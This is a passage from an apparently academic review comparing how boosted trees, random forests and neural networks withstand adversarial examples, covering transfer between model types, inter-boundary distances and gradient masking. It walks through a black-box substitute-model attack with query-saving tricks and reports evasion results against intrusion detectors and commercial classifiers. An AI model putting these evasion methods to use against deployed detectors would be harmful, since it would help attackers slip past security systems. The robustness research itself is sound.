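*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tests models on corrupted and transformed data rather than minimal perturbations. Over 49 datasets, TabPFN had an average score of 0.854 on clean data and XGBoost 0.828. Under the corruption that widened the gap most, the scores were 0.828 and 0.782, so TabPFN led by 0.046, but more than half of that lead was already present on clean data. In a condition named "mono_cube", TabPFN fell to 0.848 and XGBoost stayed at 0.828. This condition presumably cubes the features, which preserves their order and so leaves a tree's possible splits intact.

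On Adult, KRR was 11.9 points behind the network on clean data and 13.0 points behind after the attack at the smallest budget, so most of its apparent fragility at that budget is ordinary inaccuracy. The RFM went from 3.5 points behind to 26.2 points behind, so clean accuracy can't explain its poor result.

A poor model can also have high robust accuracy. If 88% of records have the same label, a classifier that always predicts that label is 88% accurate, and no attack can evade it. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether KRR's almost constant 86% on Bank Marketing reflects real robustness or a model that rarely predicts the minority label. Djilani and colleagues count only records of the positive class, so a model that always predicts "negative" scores zero, but one that always predicts "positive" gets a perfect score.

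### Does any study control for all of these?

None of these studies controls for all four of scaling, the measure of change, attack strength and clean accuracy. The next table covers the three recent evasion studies that include both boosted trees and neural networks, with the 2016 comparison for reference.

| Study | How it attacked boosted trees | Scale and measure of change | Attack strength | Clean accuracy |
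|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kantchelian and colleagues (2016) | Directly | Same for all models, four measures, images only | Exact for trees, linear models and the max-ensemble, heuristic for the tanh network | Nearly equal among non-linear models |
| Kazoom and colleagues | Directly | Weights differ between models | Same label-only search, distance from the minimum unknown | Within about 7 points for XGBoost and TabPFN |
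| Djilani and colleagues | By transfer | Common budget, with domain rules | Gradient attack suits networks only | Reported as a control |
| Nassiri and colleagues | By transfer | Common budget in standard deviations, no domain rules | Depends on the substitute for each model | Very high for all three |

The 2016 experiment is still the best controlled in one respect, because it measures exact distances for models with almost equal accuracy. The tabular studies use more relevant data and newer networks, but they don't provide minimal perturbations that are comparable between models.

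A better test is feasible for small models. An evaluator could use the exact solver to attack boosted trees and a small network with piecewise-linear units on the same tables, with the models matched for clean accuracy. The evaluator could repeat the measurement with features scaled by range and by standard deviation, and count a change of category as a single edit of a stated size. Until someone runs this test on a range of tables, the evidence supports the claim that ordinary boosted trees are easy to evade on tabular data, but not a general ranking against networks.

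## Do adversarial examples cross between trees, linear models and networks?

Two of the recent tabular studies, by Djilani and colleagues and by Nassiri and colleagues, attacked boosted trees only with adversarial examples made on neural networks. The value of such a test depends on how easily adversarial examples made on smooth models also fool trees. In 2016 Papernot and colleagues measured this kind of transfer between five kinds of classifier and found that a decision tree was the easiest to fool. But they tested a single tree, not a boosted ensemble, and most of the altered images they tested it on had changes about eleven times as large as those made against the tree itself.

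All the models sorted MNIST images into the ten digits. The next table lists each model and the method the researchers used to attack it.

| Model | Details | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Four convolutional layers, then two layers of 100 units | Fast gradient sign method |
| Logistic regression | Ten classes | Fast gradient sign method |
| Support vector machine | Linear, with one classifier per digit | Step of length ε against the weights for the correct digit |
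| Decision tree | One tree | Search for a nearby leaf with another label |
| Nearest neighbour | Copies the label of the closest training image | Fast gradient sign method on a smoothed version |

The attack on the support vector machine computes x − ε · w / ‖w‖, where w holds the weights for the correct digit, so the change has an L2 length of ε. In the smoothed nearest-neighbour classifier, every training image contributes to the label and closer images count for more, so the attacker can use gradients.

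Papernot and colleagues define transfer from a model f to a model f′ as the number of inputs for which f′(x) ≠ f′(x + δ), where δ is the change made against f. However, they report the percentage of altered images that f′ misclassifies. The two measures differ when f′ is already wrong about the unaltered image. If f′ misclassifies 12% of clean images and the attack changes none of its answers, the count is zero but the reported percentage is 12%. A single tree usually makes many more errors on MNIST than a convolutional network, so the percentage makes trees look somewhat easier to fool by transfer than they are.

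### Transfer between models of the same kind

The researchers split 50,000 training images into five sets of 10,000 and trained one model of each kind on each set. For each of the 25 models, they altered all 10,000 test images to fool it, then gave those images to the other four models of the same kind. They tuned the attacks until nearly every altered image fooled the model it was made for, which took ε = 0.3 for the fast gradient sign method and ε = 1.5 for the support vector machine.

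Logistic regression was the most vulnerable, with more than 94% of the images made for one model fooling each of the others. For neural networks, the rate was at least 49%. Examples also transferred between models of the same type for trees, support vector machines and nearest-neighbour classifiers, at rates the researchers call non-negligible, but the gap between how often examples fooled their own model and how often they fooled the other four was more visible.

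The researchers suggested non-differentiability as the explanation for trees and nearest neighbours, and training that seeks wide margins as the explanation for support vector machines. The experiment can't confirm either, because the attacks made changes of very different sizes.

Logistic regression and neural networks had the highest transfer rates, but the attacks on them also made much larger changes to the images than the attacks on trees and support vector machines did. A larger change usually moves an image further past the boundary of the model under attack, so it is more likely to cross the slightly different boundary of another model. At ε = 0.3, the fast gradient sign method can change each of 784 pixels by 0.3, which gives an L2 length of up to 0.3 × √784 = 8.4. The changes made to attack the support vector machine had a length of 1.5. The tree attack changes only the pixels that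 the tree tests on the path to the new leaf, and it has no setting for making the change larger.

Size can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers also used the fast gradient sign method on nearest-neighbour classifiers, and transfer was still weaker there. But the smoothed version of the nearest-neighbour classifier may have given poor directions for attacking the real one.

The comparison between the two linear models also counts against differentiability as a general explanation. Papernot and colleagues class the support vector machine as non-differentiable, presumably because its label jumps at the boundary. But its score is linear, like the score inside a logistic regression, and the attack follows that score's slope. Both models have a usable gradient everywhere, yet examples transferred less readily between support vector machines than between logistic regression models.

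A more specific reason to expect weak transfer between trees is that two trees trained on different images may test different pixels, even if they have learned much the same thing about digits. If one tree tests a pixel in the middle of a stroke and another tests the pixel beside it, darkening only the first pixel doesn't affect the second tree's prediction. An attack that spreads its change over the whole image would change both pixels. The 2016 experiment didn't test whether such attacks transfer between trees, so it measured the transfer of sparse changes only, not of adversarial examples in general.

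### Transfer between different kinds of model

For the second test, the researchers trained one model of each kind on all 50,000 images. They also added a sixth classifier that returns the most common answer among the five, or the lowest digit if all five disagree. They had no direct attack on this classifier, so they used it only as a target.

The table gives the main rates they report. The ranges cover examples made on different kinds of model.

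| Examples made on | Target | Share misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Support vector machine | 91.43% |
| Logistic regression | Decision tree | 87.42% |
| Logistic regression | Vote of the five models | 44.14%, the highest for this target |
| Lowest to highest source | Decision tree | 47.20% to 89.29% |
| Lowest to highest source | Neural network | 0.82% to 38.27% |

The tree was the most vulnerable target and the network the least. The nearest-neighbour classifier also resisted examples made on other models, although, like the tree, it has no gradient. The tree's vulnerability suggests that lacking a gradient does not protect a model from transferred examples.

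Adversarial examples made on logistic regression fooled every target except the network more often than examples made on the network did. Against the tree, their success rate was within two percentage points of the highest from any source. An attacker who doesn't know what kind of model a service uses might therefore do better to start with a simple linear model.

The vote did better than some of its members, probably because models can make different mistakes. Suppose logistic regression classifies an altered 3 as a 5, the support vector machine as an 8 and the tree as a 9. If the network and the nearest-neighbour classifier still classify it as a 3, those two votes are enough for the correct answer to win. The vote fails when the fooled models agree on the same wrong digit, and a rate of 44.14% suggests that they often did. This ensemble combines five different methods, so its result doesn't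 show how ensembles of trees would perform.

The network may have been fooled so rarely partly because the attack was weak. The second test seems to include examples made on the network and tried on that same network, because the researchers compare logistic regression with networks as sources of attacks on networks. If so, even a direct attack fooled it at most 38.27% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues used the same method with the same ε of 0.25 on a different network and fooled it 89.4% of the time, so a single gradient step may have worked badly on this convolutional network.

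Later summaries repeated the ranking without these complications. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) describes linear models, support vector machines, trees and ensembles as more vulnerable than networks to adversarial examples from other kinds of model. Its account of the experiment doesn't mention that the changes differed in size.

### An elevenfold difference in size

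Papernot and colleagues tried to make the second test fair by matching the average L1 size of the changes. They managed this for every source except the tree, whose changes averaged 1.05% while the others averaged 11.5%. If these percentages are shares of the largest possible change, in which all 784 pixels move across their full range, the L1 totals are about 8 for the tree and 90 for the others.

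A difference that large could by itself make the tree a poor source of adversarial examples for other models. If every weight in a linear model has size 0.1, a total change of 8 can move the score by at most 0.8, while a total change of 90 can move it by up to 9. The lowest rate against the network, 0.82%, is probably for examples made on the tree, and it is so low that ordinary errors on clean images might account for most of it.

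The size of the change alone can make transfer one-sided, as a comparison between the toy ensemble and a linear model shows. The linear model assigns the label +1 when x₁ + x₂ is at least 1, and both models label the input (0.48, 0.30) as −1. The smallest L-infinity change that fools the ensemble is 0.02, on x₁ alone. Fooling the linear model takes 0.11 on both features, rounded up here to 0.12 to move just past its boundary.

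| Change to the input | Toy ensemble | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Made for the ensemble: x₁ up by 0.02 | Fooled | Not fooled |
| Made for the linear model: both up by 0.12 | Fooled | Fooled |
| Each feature up or down by 0.12 at random | Fooled in 2 of 4 cases | Fooled in 1 of 4 cases |

Adversarial examples made for the linear model also fool the ensemble, but those made for the ensemble don't fool the linear model. The two models need not share a weakness for this to happen, because the ensemble is easier to fool. A change large enough to fool the linear model is more than large enough for the ensemble, while the smallest change that fools the ensemble is too small to fool the linear model. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) also lists the target's own vulnerability among the main factors that affect transfer.

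The last row of the table raises a harder problem for the 2016 result, because random changes fool the toy ensemble half the time without using any information about either model. Papernot and colleagues do not report a test of the tree on the same images with random noise of equal size, so we can't tell how much of the tree's 87.42% came from the direction of the changes.

The missing control matters much less for the 91.43% rate between the two linear models. Suppose a linear model has 784 weights of size 0.1 and every pixel moves by 0.25. If every pixel moves in the harmful direction, the score changes by 0.25 × 0.1 × 784 = 19.6. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel and the typical change is 0.25 × 0.1 × √784 = 0.7. Random noise would rarely fool a model that needs a well-aimed change, so the high rate is good evidence that the two linear models shared harmful directions.

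Effects don't cancel in this way along the path through a single tree. Suppose five of the comparisons on an image's path test blank pixels against thresholds just above zero, and pixels already at zero can't go lower. Random noise that raises or lowers each pixel with equal probability would leave all five comparisons unchanged only once in 32 times. In the other 97% of cases, the image would reach a different leaf. That leaf may carry the same label, so the error rate would be lower than 97%, but it could still be high.

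Such thresholds are plausible here because Andriushchenko and Hein found similar ones in ordinary boosted trees on MNIST. But nobody has published the thresholds of the tree from the 2016 test, so we don't know what share of its errors noise could have caused. The experiment shows that the tree was easy to fool with images made on another model, but not that the tree and the linear model share the same weak directions.

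### From one tree to a boosted ensemble

Random noise in the same images might do less damage to a boosted ensemble than to a single tree, because noise that pushes some of the ensemble's trees towards the wrong label may push others away from it. A change aimed at a linear model might still push many of the trees towards the wrong label. If so, the gap between the damage from noise and the damage from examples transferred from the linear model should be clearer for the ensemble than for a single tree.

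The 2016 experiment can't test this because its only tree-based target was a single decision tree. The noise control that Nassiri and colleagues used on XGBoost is better evidence of transfer to boosted trees than the high rates for the MNIST tree, but it covers only two datasets.

The choice of MNIST is another limit. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018), an earlier version of their survey, describes it as a small and less challenging dataset. Most MNIST pixels are also at the ends of their range, so changing every pixel may disrupt a tree more than changing every value in a table whose values lie far from the tree's thresholds.

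### Building a substitute from labels

In the transfer tests, the researchers trained the source models on the same labelled images as the targets, or on similar ones. A real attacker may have almost no data and no access to the model beyond its answers. Papernot and colleagues therefore refined a method for training a substitute model from those answers. The method works as follows:

1. Collect a few inputs of the right kind. The researchers used the first 100 MNIST test images.
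2. Submit each one to the target and record the label it returns.
3. Train the substitute on these inputs and labels.
4. Create a new input from each existing one by moving every pixel a small step, in a direction that the substitute's slopes determine.
5. Ask the target to label the new inputs, add them to the collection, and train a new substitute. Then repeat from step 4.

The new input in step 4 is

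x + λ · sign(J[O(x)]),

where O(x) is the target's label for x and λ is the step size, 0.1 in these experiments. J[O(x)] lists the slopes of the substitute's output for that label, one slope for each pixel. The formula needs slopes only from the substitute, so the target can be a tree.

Each round doubles the collection, from 100 images to 800 after three rounds and 6,400 after six. Every image requires one query, and a service might limit or notice that many queries. Reservoir sampling reduces the number. From a chosen round onwards, it picks a fixed number of existing images at random and extends only those. In the paper's setting, this cut the queries for ten rounds from 102,400 to 3,600.

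Their other refinement reverses the sign of the step every three rounds. A positive step makes the substitute more confident in the target's label, while a negative step makes it less confident and moves the image towards the substitute's decision boundary. Alternating the two trains the substitute on examples both well inside a class and near the boundary, which is probably why it usually improves the imitation.

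The next table shows the percentage of MNIST test images on which the substitutes gave the same label as the target. "Alternating" means the step changes sign, and "sampled" means the researchers also used reservoir sampling.

| Substitute | Network | Logistic regression | Support vector machine | Decision tree | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, basic | 78.01 | 82.17 | 79.68 | 62.75 | 81.83 |
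| Network, alternating | 89.28 | 89.16 | 83.79 | 61.10 | 85.67 |
| Network, alternating and sampled | 82.90 | 83.33 | 77.22 | 48.62 | 82.46 |
| Logistic regression, basic | 64.93 | 72.00 | 71.56 | 38.44 | 70.74 |
| Logistic regression, alternating | 69.20 | 84.01 | 82.19 | 34.14 | 71.02 |
| Logistic regression, alternating and sampled | 67.85 | 78.94 | 79.20 | 41.93 | 70.92 |

The tree was the hardest target to imitate in every row. Network substitutes matched its labels on about 49% to 63% of the images, compared with 77% to 89% for the other targets. Logistic regression substitutes matched the tree's labels on only 34% to 42%. The body of the paper names decision trees as the one exception to the method's success, although the conclusion lists them among the models the method can imitate.

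### Why the tree was hard to imitate

Papernot and colleagues again suggest non-differentiability as the cause, but their table makes this doubtful. The target returns only labels, and these jump at a boundary for every classifier, including networks. The nearest-neighbour classifier has no useful gradient either, yet network substitutes matched its labels more than 80% of the time. The shape of the tree's boundary seems a more likely cause than the lack of a gradient.

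A tree divides its inputs into boxes with flat sides, and two boxes with different labels can meet almost anywhere. A smooth substitute needs many well-placed examples to reproduce the corners of these boxes. The tree's mistakes also cause part of the mismatch, because even a substitute that recognised every digit would disagree with the tree on each image the tree gets wrong. A few hundred or a few thousand labels may not be enough to learn which images those are.

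The method of creating new images may make matters worse. It moves every pixel by 0.1, so if a tree has many thresholds just above zero, it may label the original image of a 7 correctly and the altered image incorrectly. The substitute then learns from labels that have little to do with digits, and additional rounds would add more bad labels rather than more detail about the boundary.

The results for the alternating step fit this account. It raised the match between network substitutes and the target network from 78.01% to 89.28%, but slightly lowered the match with the tree. This evidence is only indirect, because the researchers didn't compare the method with a substitute trained on unaltered images that the tree had labelled.

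The match rate also depends on the choice of substitute. Support vector machine substitutes, using a version of step 4 suited to them, matched 79.80% of the labels from another support vector machine but only about 12% of those from the network and from logistic regression. With ten digits, 12% is close to guessing. The network and logistic regression both have useful gradients, so a low match rate can result from a bad pairing of substitute and target even when the target has them.

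Being hard to imitate gave the tree little protection in the transfer test. The logistic regression was trained on the correct labels, not the tree's, and the tree still misclassified 87.42% of the images made to fool the regression. An attacker with suitable data can train an ordinary model for the same task instead of imitating the target. An attacker with only 100 images and the target's answers might find a tree harder to attack through a substitute model, but the label-only searches of Cheng and colleagues and Kazoom and colleagues don't need one.

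Papernot and colleagues also attacked digit classifiers that they had trained on commercial services from Amazon and Google. The Amazon classifier misclassified 96.19% of the adversarial images made on logistic regression substitutes after 800 queries, and the Google classifier misclassified 88.94%. Amazon's model was itself a logistic regression and Google had not disclosed its method, so neither attack is evidence about trees.

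## What decides whether an adversarial example transfers?

The 2016 transfer tests measured how often an adversarial example made on one model fools another, but they did not establish why. Researchers have since proposed explanations based on where the models' decision boundaries lie, how their gradients relate, and which features they learn. Researchers developed these explanations mainly for smooth models, so trees are a hard test of whether the explanations hold.

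### How far apart the boundaries lie

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured the distance between the boundaries of different models. From an input x, they move in a straight line along a direction d and record the distance at which model f changes its label, MinDist(f, x). The inter-boundary distance between two models along that line is

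|MinDist(f₁, x) − MinDist(f₂, x)|.

The experiments compared the decision boundaries of logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network on MNIST and on Drebin, a collection of Android apps for malware detection. Distances were measured along lines from an input towards an adversarial example, the nearest test input of another class, or a random point with another label. For most pairs of models, in all three directions, the two boundaries were closer to each other than the input was to either. Towards another class, for instance, the logistic regression's boundary was an average L2 distance of about 4 from a digit, and the other models' boundaries were within 1 of that boundary.

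When two models' decision boundaries are close together, an attack that goes slightly past one will often cross the other too. In one test, the source was an ordinary network and the target was a network trained on adversarial examples. The source's boundary was 1.64 from the input on average and the two boundaries were 0.63 apart, for a total of 2.27. The attack moved each image by 5, more than twice that total. Another attack searched only the region around the input where the source network is exactly linear, and required only that the label change. Its examples transferred 17% of the time, compared with 95% for a one-step gradient attack.

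Tramèr and colleagues did not test trees, but the toy ensemble shows what to expect. The next table lists L2 distances from (0.48, 0.30) to the ensemble's boundary and to the boundary of the linear model in the earlier transfer example, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.

| Direction | Toy ensemble | Linear model | Distance between boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ only, the shortest way to fool the ensemble | 0.020 | 0.220 | 0.200 |
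| Both features equally, the shortest way to fool the linear model | 0.028 | 0.156 | 0.127 |

The ensemble's boundary is nearer in both directions, and along x₁ a change that just fools the ensemble must be made eleven times as large to fool the linear model. The inter-boundary distance doesn't depend on which boundary comes first, but that order determines which way examples transfer. If trees usually have the nearer boundary, then under the geometric account examples should transfer to trees more easily than from them. Making a change larger than necessary is less dependable with trees, though, because an ensemble's label can flip back farther along the line.

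### A condition for transfer and a case where it fails

Tramèr and colleagues also found a condition under which a change transfers although the attacker has not looked at any model. The attacker moves each input towards the other class along the line between the class means:

δ = ½ (mean of the +1 inputs − mean of the −1 inputs), r = −ε · y · δ / ‖δ‖,

where y is the correct label and r is the perturbation.

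The target has the form f(x) = w·φ(x) + b, where φ converts the input into a list of internal features and w weights them. In a network, φ is everything before the last layer. Let δ_φ be half the difference between the class means of φ(x), and let Δ be the cosine of the angle between w and δ_φ. The perturbation changes φ(x) by α·δ_φ + β·δ_φ^⊥, where δ_φ^⊥ is a perpendicular vector of the same length. If Δ is much larger than the model's error rate and

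E[−yα] ≥ 1 + ((1 − Δ) / Δ) · E|β|,

then the perturbation fools the model with non-zero probability. In other words, moving the input towards the other class must also move its internal features that way, without too much sideways movement.

With an L2 size of 4, this perturbation cut a linear model's accuracy on the digits 3 and 7 from 98.2% to 39% and a fully connected network's from 99.3% to 43%. The accuracy of a quadratic model, which can also use products of pairs of pixels, fell from 99.3% to 51%. The condition held for all three of these models but not for a convolutional network, whose accuracy fell only from 99.9% to 76%.

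Tree ensembles also fit this form if φ(x) records which leaf the input reaches in each tree and w holds the leaf outputs. For a single stump that separates the classes perfectly, φ(x) is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it, so δ_φ is ½, Δ is 1 and there is no sideways movement. Each example adds 2 to the average on the left if it crosses the threshold and 0 if it doesn't, so the condition holds when at least half the examples cross. If every example is 0.01 from the threshold, a shift just over 0.01 is enough, but the shift must be 30 times as large if every example is 0.30 away. Whether the theorem's condition holds for trees therefore depends on where training put the thresholds.

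Transfer can also fail between two accurate models that are both easy to fool. Linear and quadratic models for 3s and 7s normally exchange adversarial examples at a rate above 60%. Tramèr and colleagues then gave two central pixels, u and v, values that could be positive or negative, so that

u · v < 0 for every 3 and u · v > 0 for every 7.

The quadratic model can use the product u·v as a perfect predictor. The linear model cannot, because no weighted sum of u and v separates the two cases. Small changes to the central pixels still fooled the quadratic model, and small changes to the rest of the image fooled the linear model, but neither kind of change transferred to the other model.

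Boosted stumps should behave like the linear model, because they add up a separate contribution from each pixel and can't represent the product. A deeper tree can represent it by splitting on u and then on v. But splitting on u alone does not help predict the label, so greedy training may never make that split. Whether a boosted model shares the quadratic model's weakness could therefore depend on its depth and on chance during training. Tramèr and colleagues did not test this prediction, which follows from the form of the models.

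### What gradients can and cannot explain

In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues approximate the target's loss near the input by a straight line. An L2 attack of size ε, made on a source model, then raises the target's loss by about ε · S · R, where

S = ‖∇ℓ‖ and R = (∇ℓ̂ · ∇ℓ) / (‖∇ℓ̂‖ ‖∇ℓ‖).

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the input and ∇ℓ̂ is the source's. S measures how sensitive the target is. R is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Among smooth models, a higher R was associated with more successful transfer.

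They also define the variability of the source's loss at a given point,

V = E[ℓ̂²] − E[ℓ̂]²,

where the averages run over models trained on different samples of data. A high V means that retraining would change the loss a great deal, so an attack may exploit an accident of one training run. More strongly regularised versions of a model, which have a lower V, generally made better sources. They worked well even when trained on a fifth of the attacker's data.

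| Quantity | For a tree ensemble |
|---|---|
| S, size of the target's gradient | Zero inside a cell, undefined at a threshold |
| R, alignment of the gradients | Undefined, because the formula divides by zero |
| V, variability of the source's loss | Defined, because it needs only values of the loss |

Raising x₁ by 0.02 flips the toy ensemble's label even though S is zero. The straight-line approximation is therefore wrong when the target is a tree, since it implies that no attack raises the loss.

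Demontis and colleagues warn that V is comparable only between models trained with the same algorithm. It therefore can't establish that a tree is a worse source than a network, even though they name decision trees among the models whose errors vary a lot between training sets.

Demontis and colleagues also tested whether attacks transfer to random forests. They used forests of 30 trees to tell the digits 8 and 9 apart, and trained the source and target models on separate sets of 5,900 images. Examples made on most of the smooth models fooled the forests with small L2 changes. In one forest, they found a node that checked whether a pixel exceeded 0.002. The attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, which changed the prediction from 9 to 8. They argue that an L2 attack changes almost every pixel and so very probably alters a feature on every path through the trees.

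Altering a feature on a path changes the forest's decision only if, in enough trees, the change crosses the threshold and leads to a leaf with another label. Thresholds just above zero make this more likely on images with many blank pixels.

The forests resisted transfer much better on Drebin, where the attacker could add at most 30 of 5,000 yes-or-no features to an app and remove none. Demontis and colleagues attribute the difference to the small number of features changed, which makes it unlikely that every tree is affected. This is plausible, but the two tests also differ in their data, the position of their thresholds and the permitted direction of change, so comparing them does not establish that the number of features is the cause.

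### Do different models learn the same fragile features?

Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that different models learn the same patterns in the data, which are predictive but easy to disturb. In one experiment, they altered images until a network assigned each a chosen wrong class, labeled the images with those classes, and trained a new network on them. The new network still classified many ordinary test images correctly, so the alterations must have contained patterns that are useful for classifying real images.

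This account predicts that adversarial examples made on a network will fool trees when both rely on the same fragile features. The direction of the change should then matter, so random noise of the same size should do much less damage. The results with the altered 3s and 7s fit this account, because adversarial examples did not transfer between models that had learned different fragile features.

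A direct test could repeat the relabelling experiment with boosted trees, training them on a network's adversarial examples with the wrong labels and then checking whether they classify ordinary records correctly. The transfer studies described here use other designs, which cannot show whether an example transfers because the tree and the network use the same feature or because the tree is generally sensitive to small changes.

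That distinction matters for a dramatic recent result on forests. Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, made adversarial examples on a convolutional network and tested them on a random forest. Changing each standardised feature by at most 0.01 reduced the forest's accuracy from 99.98% to about 27%. The network still classified 95.5% of the altered records correctly.

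Most of the changes that fooled the forest had thus not fooled the network they were made on. Tramèr and colleagues define transfer more strictly, counting an example only if it fools the source model and both models were right about the original. Fewer than 5% of Raj and colleagues' altered records could meet that definition. Their result is therefore only weak evidence that the forest shared the network's fragile features, though it is strong evidence that the forest was brittle.

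The choice of features may explain some of this brittleness. The 30 features include flow identifiers and timestamps, both converted to numbers. If each kind of attack ran during a particular period, a tree could classify it by a narrow range of timestamps, and a tiny change to a record's timestamp could move it out of that range.

Noise tests on other traffic data suggest that a random forest isn't necessarily sensitive to every small change. In *Boundary-Seeking GAN-Augmented TabTransformer for Adversarially Robust Intrusion Detection*, Basuki and Kurniasih (2026) added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to standardised features of harmless traffic. A single decision tree then raised false alarms on 11.94% of the records it had classified correctly, while a random forest raised none. This fits the earlier suggestion that noise partly cancels across many trees while an aimed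 attack does not, but the two studies can't confirm it because they used different datasets.

### Sparse changes made on networks

Whether changing a few features fools a forest seems to depend on which features change and by how much. *Explainable and Transferable Adversarial Attack for ML-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (2024) tests JSMA, an attack that makes large changes to the few features with the most influence on a neural network. The examples fooled the network they were made on 89.9% of the time, XGBoost 7.35% of the time, and a random forest 0% of the time. The study's own attack, designed to transfer, had an average success rate above 70% across models.

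Moore, Hammerla and Watkins (2019), in *Explaining Deep Learning Models with Constrained Adversarial Examples*, also changed only a few features, but their adversarial examples often transferred. Their method, CADEX, is meant to explain loan decisions by finding a similar applicant who would have received the opposite answer. It follows a network's gradient, but changes only 5, 7 or 10 attributes and stops when the label flips. The data covered 1,000 loan applicants, and the network had one hidden layer of 15 units.

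They then tried the altered applications on a forest of 100 trees, using only applicants on whom the two models had originally agreed. Over 100 runs, 86.1% of the altered applications fooled the forest too. Each applicant had up to ten altered applications, and for 95.2% of applicants, at least one fooled the forest.

CADEX limits the number of changes but not their size. In one example, it raised an applicant's length of employment from under a year to between four and seven years and changed the purpose of the loan from a new car to a used one. Edits like these can cross many trees' thresholds at once if the trees rely on the same attributes as the network. Shared features could explain the high transfer rate, but Moore and colleagues did not compare it with the rate for random edits of the same size or test transfer from the forest to the network.

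An attack's transfer rate can depend heavily on the size of its changes. *Comprehensive Botnet Detection by Mitigating Adversarial Attacks* (2024) took adversarial examples made on a neural network and tested them on a decision tree that misclassified 3.42% of unaltered records. For one traffic feature, an attack based on a generative network raised the tree's error rate to about 85%, but the rate fell to about 15% as the changes became smaller in L2 distance. Under a different attack that looks for small changes, the error rate stayed near 3.42% for most features.

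### Transfer in both directions on tabular data

Djilani and colleagues measured transfer in both directions between trees and networks. They generated adversarial examples with CAA at a budget of 0.5 and tested each model's examples on all the other models. Against XGBoost and random forests, CAA used only its genetic search.

The table summarises their results for five specialised tabular networks, but not for the two foundation models. Each entry shows how many percentage points the target's accuracy on positive records fell, on average.

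| Data | Networks to XGBoost | XGBoost to networks | Networks to forest | Forest to networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit requests | 41.1 | 21.2 | 40.8 | 16.5 |
| Phishing links | 31.0 | 12.3 | 15.4 | 13.3 |
| Intensive care | 12.7 | 6.3 | 11.7 | 2.0 |

In every average, adversarial examples do more damage when transferred from networks to trees than the other way around. The same is true of 26 of the 30 individual pairings. Three of the four exceptions involve TabNet, a network that selects a few features at each step, somewhat as a tree does.

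The two directions of transfer can't be compared fairly, because the attack on trees is weaker. On the credit data, the forest kept 27.5% accuracy under direct attack but only 6.5% on examples made against a network called VIME. The transferred attack could do that much better only if the direct search had missed many adversarial examples. The direct search also tries to keep its changes small, so its examples may barely cross the tree model's decision boundary and may not go far enough to cross another model's.

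Similarity between models doesn't explain the pattern well either. The forest and XGBoost both split on thresholds, but examples made on the forest reduced XGBoost's accuracy on the credit data by only 25.8 points. Examples made on the five networks reduced it by an average of 41.1 points.

Adversarial examples made on boosted trees can transfer well to other kinds of model. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) compared several models as sources of examples for attacking language models that classify network traffic. Over eight combinations of model and data, examples made on XGBoost succeeded 50.1% of the time and examples made on logistic regression 50.5%. In one combination, the success rates were 47.9% for XGBoost, 47.8% for a small neural network and 56.6% for logistic regression.

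### Is TabTransformer harder to fool by transfer?

TabTransformer is a neural network that uses attention to interpret each feature in the context of the others. Basuki and Kurniasih cite Djilani and colleagues for the claim that adversarial examples transfer less to TabTransformer than to random forests, XGBoost and other tabular models, but the published transfer results don't support the claim as stated.

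The next table gives the average fall in percentage points. It excludes TabTransformer and the two tree models as sources, so that all three targets face the same examples from the remaining six.

| Data | TabTransformer | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit requests | 29.2 | 37.4 | 38.9 |
| Phishing links | 38.7 | 14.0 | 30.8 |
| Intensive care | 6.6 | 15.1 | 15.1 |

TabTransformer lost less accuracy than the trees on two datasets and more on the third. STG, a network that learns to ignore some features, lost less than TabTransformer on all three. On the credit data, no other model's adversarial examples lowered STG's accuracy by more than 6.2 points.

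Basuki and Kurniasih did not test transfer between models. Their evidence is how much each model's score changed on attack traffic from a generator, after the models had trained on that generator's output. For botnet traffic, TabTransformer's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose by 24.75%, while a decision tree's rose by 3.52%. But TabTransformer started at 0.59. A model that starts at 0.95 can improve by at most about 5%, so this comparison favours models that do badly on ordinary data.

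### Why transfer may be easier towards trees

A plausible explanation for the lopsided results is that attacks on smooth models tend to change many features by a noticeable amount, while attacks on trees make changes that are sparse, tiny or both. This is an inference from how the models work.

Suppose each tree in a forest tests ten features on an input's path, chosen at random from 784. An attack that changes five features would alter at least one tested feature in about 6% of the trees, and an attack that changes 400 would do so in 99.9%. Real trees reuse informative features, and attacks on networks also target those features, so a sparse attack can affect the paths in far more trees than this calculation suggests. The contrast between JSMA and CADEX could come from how many features they change and which ones, as well as from the size of the changes.

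The earlier example of 100 stumps shows that an attack can change many features and still fail to transfer. Moving every feature by 0.01 flips the stumps' label but not the linear model's, which flips only after every feature has moved by about 0.80. By then, every stump has crossed its threshold.

An attacker could enlarge a change crafted against a tree model to help it transfer, but the tree gives little guidance on how. Once a feature passes the tree's last threshold for it, moving it further doesn't affect the tree's score, even if it would affect a smooth model's. With a smooth source model, the attacker can still follow the gradient after that model's label has changed.

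If this explanation is right, the gap should shrink when attackers change the same number of features by the same amounts in both directions of transfer. Djilani and colleagues set the same maximum budget for both directions, but they use different attacks and do not match the changes actually made. Demontis and colleagues compare broad with sparse changes, but on different datasets and only with forests as targets.

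## When does non-differentiability only hide a weakness?

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are useless to an attacker but adversarial examples still lie close to ordinary inputs. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) used the term more broadly, for any defence that leaves a model without useful gradients, such as replacing a neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier. They argued that these defences hide the directions in which a model is sensitive but don't remove them, so an attacker can find them by training a substitute model.

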